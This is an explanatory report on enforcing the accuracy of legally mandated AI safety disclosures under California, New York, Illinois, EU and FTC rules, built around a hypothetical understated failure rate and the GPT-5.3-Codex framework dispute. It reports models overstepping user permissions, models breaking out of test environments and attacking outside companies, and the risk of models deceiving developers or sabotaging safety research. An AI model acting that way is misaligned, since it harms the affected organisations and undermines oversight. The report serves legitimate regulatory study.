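# Enforcing the accuracy of mandated AI safety disclosures

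## What developers must disclose and who checks it

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents describing what each model can do, which dangers they tested for, what the tests found and which safeguards they put in place. These disclosures were voluntary for years, until the European Union made some of them mandatory in August 2025. California did the same in January 2026, and laws passed in New York and Illinois start to apply in January 2027. The developer runs most of the tests and keeps the records, so an outsider usually cannot tell whether a reported failure rate is right. Enforcing accuracy means finding false or misleading statements in these documents, getting the developer to correct them, and penalising it if it refuses or keeps making them.

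The state laws take their shared vocabulary from *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later rounds of fine-tuning. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The documents mainly concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

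### Four kinds of document

A system card, also called a model card, is released with a particular model and describes its capabilities, test results, risks and safeguards. To take an invented example, a card might state that "in simulated office tasks, the model took an action it had no permission for in at most 1% of runs." Anyone with the model and the test could repeat that measurement.

A safety framework is the developer's standing document on how it will assess and limit severe risks across all its models. California law calls it a frontier AI framework and requires it to cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds that trigger precautions, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company. A claim in a framework might read, "We will not release a model that can give expert-level help with a biological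 weapon until an outside team has tested its safeguards." This is a promise about conduct, so it can become untrue a year later even if the developer meant it when publishing the framework.

California requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. For example, a developer might state that an independent laboratory took part in its cyberattack tests. A system card that contains the required information counts as a transparency report, so the two will often be one document.

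In the EU, developers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable, and describe what they did in a Model Report. They send the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. A developer might write, "Our filters blocked 99.5% of requests for help with growing a dangerous virus, and we therefore judge the risk acceptable." Either the measurement or the conclusion drawn from it can be wrong. The code covers systemic risk, which is broader than California's catastrophic risk and includes large-scale negative effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act applies to models with systemic risk.

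### From voluntary practice to legal duty

California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already made publishing these frameworks an industry best practice, but that reporting across the industry was still too uneven to protect the public. They therefore made reporting mandatory and standardised.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* traces the law back to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability, adopt safety protocols before training began and undergo annual independent audits. Newsom asked for an approach with a firmer basis in evidence, a state working group wrote a report, and in 2025 the legislature passed a narrower bill without those requirements. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law mainly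 requires developers to write down their own precautions, publish them, follow them and tell the truth about them. Because developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, the law depends heavily on the accuracy of their accounts, and it provides few other protections if those accounts are false.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it lacked specificity, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to use the template and the first to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

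The EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate and document their models, and the code of practice, which the Commission released in July 2025, later gave them one way to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Providers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show the Commission by other adequate means that they do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the code's third draft with what leading companies had already committed to. The evaluation organisation METR has since written *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, which draws on both the EU code and California's SB 53. If developers use one framework for both, the same error can reach regulators in Europe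 and California.

### The regimes compared

The American entries below follow three statutes: SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The South Korean row only outlines that country's AI Basic Act and is less certain than the rest because it has not been checked against the statutory text.

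| Regime | Document | Public or confidential | Recipient | Enforcer | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; transparency report | Public, with redactions | Anyone, on the developer's website | Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use of models | Confidential | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
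| EU AI Act | Technical documentation | Confidential | AI Office and national authorities, on request | European Commission, through the AI Office | Duty from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Public | Anyone | European Commission, through the AI Office | As above |
| EU code of practice (signatories) | Safety framework; Model Report | Full versions confidential | AI Office | European Commission, through the AI Office | As above |
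| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework; transparency report | Public, with redactions | Anyone, on the developer's website | Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use of models | Confidential | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Transparency report | Public, with redactions | Anyone, on the developer's website | Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
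| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework | Public, with redactions | Anyone, on the developer's website | Attorney General | 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use of models | Confidential | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Results of risk assessment and mitigation for very large models | Government filing | Ministry of Science and ICT | Ministry of Science and ICT | 22 January 2026 |

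The European dates come from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). New models had to comply from August 2025, the Commission could start enforcing a year later, and providers of older models have until August 2027.

Illinois sets no separate start date for the transparency report, so the reporting duty begins when the Act takes effect in January 2027, a year before the framework duty. During that year, a large developer must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though California does. The Illinois Act also calls for machine-readable risk summaries, with the stated aim of making claims about models easier to verify.

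New York and California require the same list of contents in frameworks and transparency reports, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the documents as identical. But New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires only that it describe how it "approaches" them. A New York framework may therefore contain more statements specific enough to be wrong.

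### Public statements and confidential filings

California's law mainly regulates what developers tell the public. A frontier developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also must not make such statements about its compliance with its own framework. The law provides a defence for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Because the documents are on a website, rivals, academics and customers can compare them with how the model behaves. As worded, the ban is not limited to published statements, so it also covers the confidential summaries developers send to the Office of Emergency Services.

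SB 53 gives no California agency the task of checking whether system cards or frameworks are true, though the Office of Emergency Services must review reports of serious safety incidents. The Attorney General can sue over a false system card or framework, but someone has to notice it first. Developers may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years, so the evidence should still exist if a case is brought. A smaller gap is that the penalty clause names only large developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers small ones.

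In the EU, most of the detail goes to the regulator. Under *Article 53* in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a provider must keep technical documentation, including its testing process and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. The Office must keep it confidential. The only document Article 53 requires a provider to publish is a summary of its training content. Signatories of the code also give the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. The code provides for published summaries of frameworks and Model Reports only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

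So the two systems are likely to miss different errors. The AI Office can see material that no outsider in California will read, and it can ask for more. But its own staff and advisers must find most of the mistakes, because the outsiders who might have spotted them do not have the document. In California, many people could check a disclosure, but they see only what the developer chose to publish.

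New York's law is somewhat closer to the European model. It creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, that can write rules and consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks. The Attorney General brings cases over false safety claims, while the office's own penalties concern a separate filing about the company's identity, ownership and contacts, and the related fees. Davis Wright Tremaine credits the department with broad enforcement authority, but the statute gives it less power over false safety claims than that description suggests.

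### What US federal law requires

No federal statute requires AI developers to publish system cards or safety frameworks. A Reuters explainer carried by CNA in September 2026 found no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour or alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. A company that sees such behaviour in its own tests may not have to report it to anyone. Senators were considering bills to change this, including one on incident reporting.

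General business law partly covers AI safety disclosures. Securities and Exchange Commission rules require a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive practices, and CNA lists inaccurate claims about safeguards among the possible targets. The FTC could use this power against a false system card, but not to make a developer publish a system card in the first place.

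### The running example

Suppose that a large frontier developer sells its models in California and the EU and has signed the code of practice. Its new model carries out tasks on a computer within permissions that the user sets. Before release, the developer tests the model in a simulated workplace, where each test run is a complete attempt at one task. It counts the runs in which the model oversteps its permissions, for instance by opening a server that the user had put off limits. The developer states in its system card that the model took unauthorised actions in at most 1% of test runs, but the true rate is 3%. A customer who gives the model 10,000 similar tasks should therefore expect it to overstep its permissions in about 300 of them, rather than at most 100. The developer repeats the 1% figure in its Model Report to the AI Office. Its next two system cards, for later models, contain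 similar errors.

The 1% in the example could have come from a faulty scoring program, a decision to leave out unfavorable runs, or a lie, and a regulator that has seen only the first card cannot tell which. By the third card, bad luck is a poor explanation, but the developer could still have kept reusing a single faulty program.

A regulator that suspects such an error can begin with an information request, a formal demand for documents or answers. It can then send a private warning, an unpublished notice that it believes the developer broke a rule and expects a correction. It can go further with public censure, naming the company and publishing its finding. A formal direction legally requires the developer to do something, such as correct the card, and a court can do the same with an injunction. The last step is a fine, which in New York and Illinois can be higher for a repeated violation.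 Few regulators hold all these powers over AI developers. For a false system card, SB 53 itself provides only a civil penalty that the Attorney General must win in court, although it leaves remedies under other laws intact. The Future of Life Institute notes that the European Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model and have it recalled.

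## When a disclosure counts as inaccurate in law

To censure or fine a developer, a regulator must show which rule the developer broke, and a wrong number in a system card does not always break one. California excuses some honest errors. It also lets the Attorney General penalise failures that involve no false statement, such as ignoring a safety framework that the developer wrote in good faith.

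### Five ways a disclosure can go wrong

The simplest fault is a false statement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) contains a trivial one. The card reports how four models did in 15 simulated attacks on computer networks. The results table shows that GPT-5.2-Codex solved a scenario named Leaked Token and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed it, but OpenAI wrote below the table that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the only earlier model to solve it. The overall pass rates match the table, so the sentence is probably the mistake, and hardly anyone would act differently because of it. OpenAI's presenters made a bigger error at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, when they showed a chart that gave the model a 50% rate of deception on a set of coding tasks. The company's written announcement gave 16.5%.

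A developer can also mislead by omitting something a reader needs to understand a true statement. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 80% of the simulated attacks, but OpenAI counted an attack as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. OpenAI explained this, but without the explanation a reader might think the model succeeds in 80% of attempts. OpenAI also disclosed that it had run only 34 of the 40 challenges in another cyberattack test. By contrast, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company assured the public its experiments ran under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that AI agents had escaped.

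Other statements are true when a developer publishes them but become outdated when it changes a safeguard or finds a flaw in an old test. During the release of GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI discovered an unintended weakness in a test scenario called Leaked Token. It fixed the scenario before testing GPT-5.3-Codex, which then failed it, so the weakness may have made it easier for the older model to pass. OpenAI reported the fix in the new system card, but someone relying on the old card might never see it. It also warned that it had tested one of its monitoring systems with earlier versions of the model and under an earlier policy.

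Sometimes the document is missing or late. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one about six weeks later. Researchers at rival companies criticised xAI publicly, but neither California's reporting duty nor the EU's had started when the model came out. The same delay would now violate California's SB 53, which requires a developer to publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a model. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing its model card, and called the release experimental. Calling a release experimental would probably not excuse a late report under SB 53, because the law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use.

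The remaining fault is publishing an accurate framework and then not following it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of this in February 2026, five days after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

### What SB 53 prohibits

The Attorney General would have to establish each of several elements to prove a violation of the ban on false statements. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, sets them out.

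The ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk or its management and, if the developer is large, statements about how it follows its own framework. It doesn't cover a false claim about how well a model writes code, unless the developer uses it to argue that the model is safe from catastrophe. The ban can therefore apply to a test result in one chapter of a system card but not to the same result in another.

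The statement must also be false or misleading, so one that is literally true can still violate the ban if it misleads. The ban does not cover complete silence, because it applies only to statements. If a developer says nothing about a topic that SB 53 requires it to cover, such as the involvement of outside evaluators, the Attorney General would do better to argue that the developer failed to publish a compliant document.

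The error must be material, but the legislature did not define that word for this purpose. In securities cases, American courts ask whether a reasonable investor would probably have considered the fact important, and a California judge could adapt that test. The difficulty is deciding whose judgement should replace the investor's. A customer who wants to let a model manage its servers cares about different errors from a legislator who wants to know whether the model could help build a weapon. The mistaken sentence about Leaked Token would matter to neither. An error that wrongly placed a model below a danger threshold in the developer's framework would matter to almost any reader, because the thresholds determine which safeguards the developer applies.

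Even a material falsehood is lawful if the developer both made it in good faith and was reasonable to do so under the circumstances. According to the Assembly Committee, legislators added this exception to the bill, along with several other concessions, to answer its opponents. Good faith depends on what the developer believed, while reasonableness depends on whether a careful company would have made the statement with the same information. An engineer who sincerely trusts a scoring program that nobody has checked may be acting in good faith but not reasonably.

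The exception is defensible because measuring what an AI model can do is difficult, and developers who faced penalties for every honest mistake might stop saying anything about catastrophic risk beyond the legal minimum. However, it also makes the law harder to enforce. An outsider can show that a number is wrong, but the Attorney General needs the developer's test logs and internal messages to learn what the developer knew. California courts usually expect whoever relies on an exception to prove that it applies. If they do the same here, the developer will have to produce that evidence.

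SB 53 separately requires large frontier developers to implement and comply with their frameworks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* likewise treats false statements about a framework and failures to comply with it as different violations. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misreads its own framework can still be liable for not following it.

A developer can break its framework, though, only if it promised something definite. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Those standards are demanding for a young industry, but the frameworks' vague wording is a problem regardless. Most companies used phrases such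 as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. A company that promises to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. Stelling and colleagues concluded that what counts as a violation of a framework under SB 53 "remains legally unclear".

SB 53's penalty section, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, lists four grounds for a penalty: failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a banned statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with one's own framework. All four apply only to large developers, so a company with $400 million in revenue that lies about catastrophic risk breaks SB 53 but faces no penalty under it. The Attorney General might still sue that company under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and deceptive business practices.

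The wording may still change. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it.

### The European and federal tests

Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplied "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The word "incomplete" covers omissions, so the Commission does not have to argue that silence counts as a statement. The article does not require the error to be material and has no good-faith exception. But the Commission must show at least negligence, so an error that no careful provider could have caught would probably go unpunished in Europe too.

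It is unclear whether the penalty for incorrect information covers the Model Report. The phrase about incorrect information appears in the same clause as the penalty for not answering a formal information request. A provider could therefore argue that it covers only answers to such requests, and not a report the company sent because it had signed the voluntary code. The Commission could avoid this dispute by formally requesting the same figures. It could also argue that a provider with badly wrong test results had not met Article 55's requirement to evaluate its model properly.

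The EU deals with stale information more directly than California does. Article 53 requires providers to keep their technical documentation up to date, and signatories of the code agree to update a Model Report when they have reason to think something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risk. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified model and a yearly review of the framework, but it contains no general duty to correct an old system card.

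In the United States, under a test the FTC set out in 1983, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably in the circumstances about a material point, meaning one likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It presumes that express claims are material, and it expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

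In 2025 the FTC applied this test to Workado, a company that advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency alleged that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content. A false failure rate in a system card is the same kind of claim. The FTC's test works less well for dangers that customers do not bear. A business that buys a coding assistant may not care whether the model could help a stranger grow a virus, so a false statement about that risk could mislead the public badly without affecting any purchase.

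| Fault | California SB 53 | EU AI Act | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Violation if material and on a covered subject, unless made in good faith and reasonable | Violation if intentional or negligent | Deceptive if material and likely to mislead a reasonable customer |
| Misleading omission | Violation if it makes a statement misleading, or if required content is missing | "Incomplete" information covered expressly | Covered |
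| Stale statement | No general duty to correct an old card | Duty to keep technical documentation up to date | Deceptive if the company keeps using the claim to sell |
| Missing or late document | Violation, with no good-faith exception | Violation if the Act requires the document | No general duty to publish |
| Framework not followed | Violation, with no good-faith exception | Violation if the provider also fails to manage systemic risk as the Act requires | Deceptive if the promise misled customers |

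### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by carrying out complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. In the system card, OpenAI said that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but would treat it as High because it could not rule this out. Chief executive Sam Altman was more definite on X, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

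To guard against criminals misusing the model, OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and restricted some accounts. The Midas Project's complaint was about a different danger, that the model itself might deceive its developers, sabotage safety research or hide what it can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's argument that the framework required safeguards against such behaviour once a model was High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them.

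OpenAI had written in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework was ambiguous and could give the impression that every internal deployment of a High cybersecurity model needed these safeguards. It said it had meant that they were necessary only when the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

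The case for OpenAI is, first, that requiring both hacking skill and autonomy fits the purpose of the safeguards. A model that is good at hacking but loses track of a long task is unlikely to escape from the company's computers or secretly sabotage months of research, so OpenAI could have held this interpretation all along. OpenAI also published the interpretation on the day of the release, so nobody who read the card was misled about what it had done. Finally, there was some evidence that the model lacked autonomy, because it solved none of the security company Irregular's tests on attacks that required planning over several stages.

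The case against OpenAI begins with the text. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said the requirement did not look ambiguous to him. If OpenAI did find it ambiguous, it could have changed the framework before the release. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI instead used a note about one model to give its interpretation of the existing wording.

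The evidence on autonomy was also weaker than the spokesperson's statement implied. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had seen the model make new findings after tens of hours of work. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI was inconsistent in assuming High cybersecurity capability because it could not rule it out, while relying on the absence of evidence for autonomy, which it had no good way to test.

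To win a case for failure to follow the framework, the Attorney General would first have to show that SB 53 covered the company and the model, and that the Preparedness Framework was the framework OpenAI had adopted under the law. He would then have to prove that the version in force required the safeguards for this model, and that OpenAI used the model internally without them. The last point may be the easiest to prove, because OpenAI wrote in the card that its monitoring of internal use checked activity only afterwards and would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against these risks. He would not have to prove harm or bad faith.

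So the case would depend mainly on how a court reads an unclear framework. Judges often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they are more cautious about penalising someone for breaking an unclear rule, which would help OpenAI. A framework has something in common with both a contract and a rule, because the developer writes it and the state enforces it.

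A false-statement claim would be harder to prove. The Attorney General would have to show that OpenAI's statement that it had complied was materially false or misleading, and OpenAI could answer that it believed its interpretation and had published it. A court could find that interpretation wrong but reasonable, in which case the false-statement claim would fail but the claim about the framework could still succeed.

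No official finding on the allegation has followed. In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that the Midas Project's founder said those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. They were different models, so the attack does not prove what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, but it does mean that OpenAI's own narrower reading would probably have required the safeguards by July.

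### Applying the tests to the 1% claim

The 1% claim in the running example is false, since the true rate is 3%, but SB 53 bans it only if it is also about catastrophic risk. Opening a server that a user had put off limits is not itself a catastrophe, but the law includes evading a user's control among the behaviours that could lead to one. If the developer used the 1% figure to argue that the model was unlikely to escape control, the ban probably applies. If the figure appeared only in a chapter on how reliably the product follows office rules, the developer has a good defence.

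Whether the error is material depends on what would have changed if the developer had reported the true rate of 3% instead of 1%. Suppose the developer's framework requires extra monitoring for any model with a rate above 2%. The error then allowed the developer to release the model without monitoring it had promised, and few judges would call that unimportant. If the threshold were 10%, the Attorney General would have to show that the error mattered to other readers, such as customers who expected a third as many incidents.

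The good-faith exception depends on how the error arose. A developer that lied cannot use it. A developer that left out unfavourable runs without saying so would need an honest and sensible reason, such as a computer failure that spoiled them. A faulty scoring program is a harder case. An employee who read 300 randomly chosen test runs would have found about nine unauthorised actions, compared with about three expected from the published figure. A court might well think that a company about to publish a safety claim should have checked that much.

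The exact wording of the framework could also decide the case. If the framework requires extra monitoring whenever the model's actual rate is above 2%, the developer failed to comply, and its good faith is no defence. If the framework requires extra monitoring only when the developer's tests show a rate above 2%, the developer arguably complied, because its faulty tests showed 1%.

The Commission could ask whether the developer was negligent when it repeated the figure in its Model Report, and the missing check would again be the main evidence. The FTC would have the easiest case, even if the mistake was honest, because the developer made an express numerical claim about its product that customers could reasonably rely on when deciding how much access to give the model.

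### One continuing violation or several

SB 53 sets its penalty per violation but does not specify how to count violations. Nolan suggests in a February article that the penalty could depend on how long a developer fails to comply, but the penalty section mentions only the severity of the violation. Under the FTC Act, by contrast, each day that a company continues to disobey a final FTC order is a separate violation. Without a similar rule in SB 53, the most natural reading is that a developer makes a statement at the time of publication. A false system card that stays online for a year would then be one continuing violation.

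Each new card is a new statement, so the developer in the running example probably committed three violations by publishing three cards for three models, even if the same faulty program produced every wrong figure. The developer would argue that it made one mistake. European competition law gives that argument some support, since it can treat several acts as a single continuous infringement if they form part of one overall plan. If the Commission applied the same approach under the AI Act, the developer that deliberately hid the true rate would have a better claim to a single infringement than one that overlooked a bug, because the latter had no plan. However, it would have to prove that it planned the concealment.

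Separate violations do not necessarily justify the harsher response that repeated violations do. If the developer published all three cards before anyone noticed the error, it never ignored a warning. But if a customer reported the problem after the first card and the developer still used the same program for the second, the second violation followed a notice, and the developer can no longer easily claim that its figure was reasonable.

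Failing to follow a framework is slightly different, because the fault is in the developer's conduct rather than in a publication. A developer that runs a model without a promised safeguard remains in breach until it adds the safeguard or stops using the model. If it then releases another model without the same safeguard, the Attorney General can treat that as a new violation.

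## How regulators learn of errors: information requests, incident reports and whistleblowers

A regulator looking for false figures in safety disclosures starts with little more than the developer's documents. It depends on customers, researchers, employees and the developer itself for further information.

### Comparing documents and checking them from outside

The method that takes the least work is to compare a developer's documents. A regulator can check a system card against the previous model's card, the developer's safety framework or a confidential filing about the same model. The Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on a comparison of the system card with OpenAI's framework. Such comparisons can show that a developer dropped a test, changed how it counts a success or restated an old result without explaining why. The AI Office can also compare a Model Report with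 the public card and ask about any figure that differs.

The method fails when the developer makes the same mistake every time. If one faulty scoring program produced the figure in all three cards of the running example, the figures would match, and a reader might take that as a sign that they were reliable.

Outside researchers can avoid this problem by testing the model themselves. The FTC cited independent testing when it challenged Workado's claim of 98% accuracy. A customer's own records can also expose an error, if there are enough of them. If a model oversteps its permissions in three of a customer's 100 separate tasks, that is weak evidence that the true rate is above 1%, because a 1% rate would produce three or more incidents about 8% of the time. At the same 1% rate, the probability of 30 or more incidents in 1,000 tasks is below one in a million.

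The developer could still answer that the customer's tasks were harder than its test, or that the customer used a different version of the model. The customer's records also would not show whether the discrepancy came from a bug or a lie.

### Incident reports as a cross-check

Regulators can compare a developer's system card, which describes how it expects a model and its safeguards to behave, with its incident reports, which must describe what actually happened. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements*. In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office.

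Incident reports can reveal errors that the developer did not know about. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The testing company Irregular had misconfigured the environment, so the model had a real internet connection when it should have been working in a simulation, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. If a developer had stated in a system card that its cybersecurity tests ran without internet access, a report of such an incident would prove the statement false, even if everyone involved had believed it.

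Incident reports are much less useful for checking a failure rate. A single unauthorised action is compatible with a rate of 0.01%, 1% or 3%. Many of the failures counted in a rate are never reported, because SB 53 covers only serious events, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Opening the wrong server during an office task would usually not qualify. Outsiders will also have trouble matching reports to system cards, because the information that the Office of Emergency Services starts publishing in 2027 will be anonymised and combined.

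The more basic weakness is that the developer has to notice the incident and then report it. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that companies had sent in incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She said that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their AI agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

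When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in July, Commission officials said that both companies had told them before going public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Virkkunen also said that other companies had had incidents, and she did not specify which ones the Commission had first read about in the news, so her remark does not mean that OpenAI and Anthropic hid theirs. But if the Commission learns of some incidents from the press, there may be others that neither has heard of, so it can't treat a lack of reports as evidence that a developer's safety claims are true.

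### Complaints

A customer who finds 30 unauthorised actions in 1,000 tasks might want to tell a regulator. In the EU, only some customers have a formal channel for complaining to the AI Office. Article 89(2) of the AI Act allows a "downstream provider", a company that builds its own AI system on somebody else's general-purpose model, to complain that the model's provider broke the rules. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to identify themselves, explain why they qualify, give reasons for the complaint and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. A small software company may hesitate to identify itself if its product depends on the model it is complaining about.

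A business that only uses the model can't use this channel, and neither can a university researcher. The AI Office has a more general Complaint Tool that is open to any person or organisation, but according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*, it covers AI systems within the Office's exclusive remit. A system is a product such as a chatbot, as distinct from the model underneath it. A researcher who finds a false failure rate in a system card could still write to the AI Office, but the Act gives that letter no special status. The researcher might do better to persuade the Commission's scientific panel of independent experts, which can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider.

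A regulator that waits for complaints may learn little, as New York City's experience shows. Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants to have the tools audited for bias and to publish the results. The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the city's enforcement and called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Part of the problem, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), was that the city had trouble identifying a violation when an employer did not disclose that it used AI, and applicants often didn't know that a tool had screened them, so they couldn't complain about it.

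The city also did a poor job of handling the complaints it did receive. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists inconsistent intake of complaints, incomplete records and little enforcement on the city's own initiative. The city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The city had also reviewed some employers itself. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the city had missed, while the city had found one. These numbers come from a secondary summary, so they are less certain than the audit's general conclusion, and nobody had proved that the potential violations were real. If the numbers are right, proactive checks would not have been enough without reviewers who could recognise a bad document.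 Compliance with Local Law 144 is also easier to check than the accuracy of an AI safety disclosure. A reviewer can look for a published bias audit on an employer's website, but can't tell from a system card alone whether its failure rate is true.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can tell a regulator what a company knew and when, which no outside test can establish. In the running example, an engineer might have warned her manager that the scoring program missed two thirds of the unauthorised actions. Her message would be strong evidence against applying the good-faith exception in California, and strong evidence of intent or negligence in the EU.

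SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing a covered employee for disclosing information if she has reasonable cause to believe it shows either that the developer violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. The developer also may not use a contract or company policy to prevent such a disclosure. The employee can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, her superiors or a colleague with power to investigate, but the law doesn't protect her for going to a newspaper. Because reasonable cause is enough, she keeps the protection even if the system card she reported turns out to be accurate or the error immaterial.

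The main limit on these protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the safety testing team probably qualifies, but a marketing employee who sees the company knowingly put a false figure into a launch presentation probably doesn't. California's general whistleblower law may still protect her. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and monthly updates on the company's response. Internal reports could lead the company to correct errors before any regulator hears of them, and they leave a record that the company was warned.

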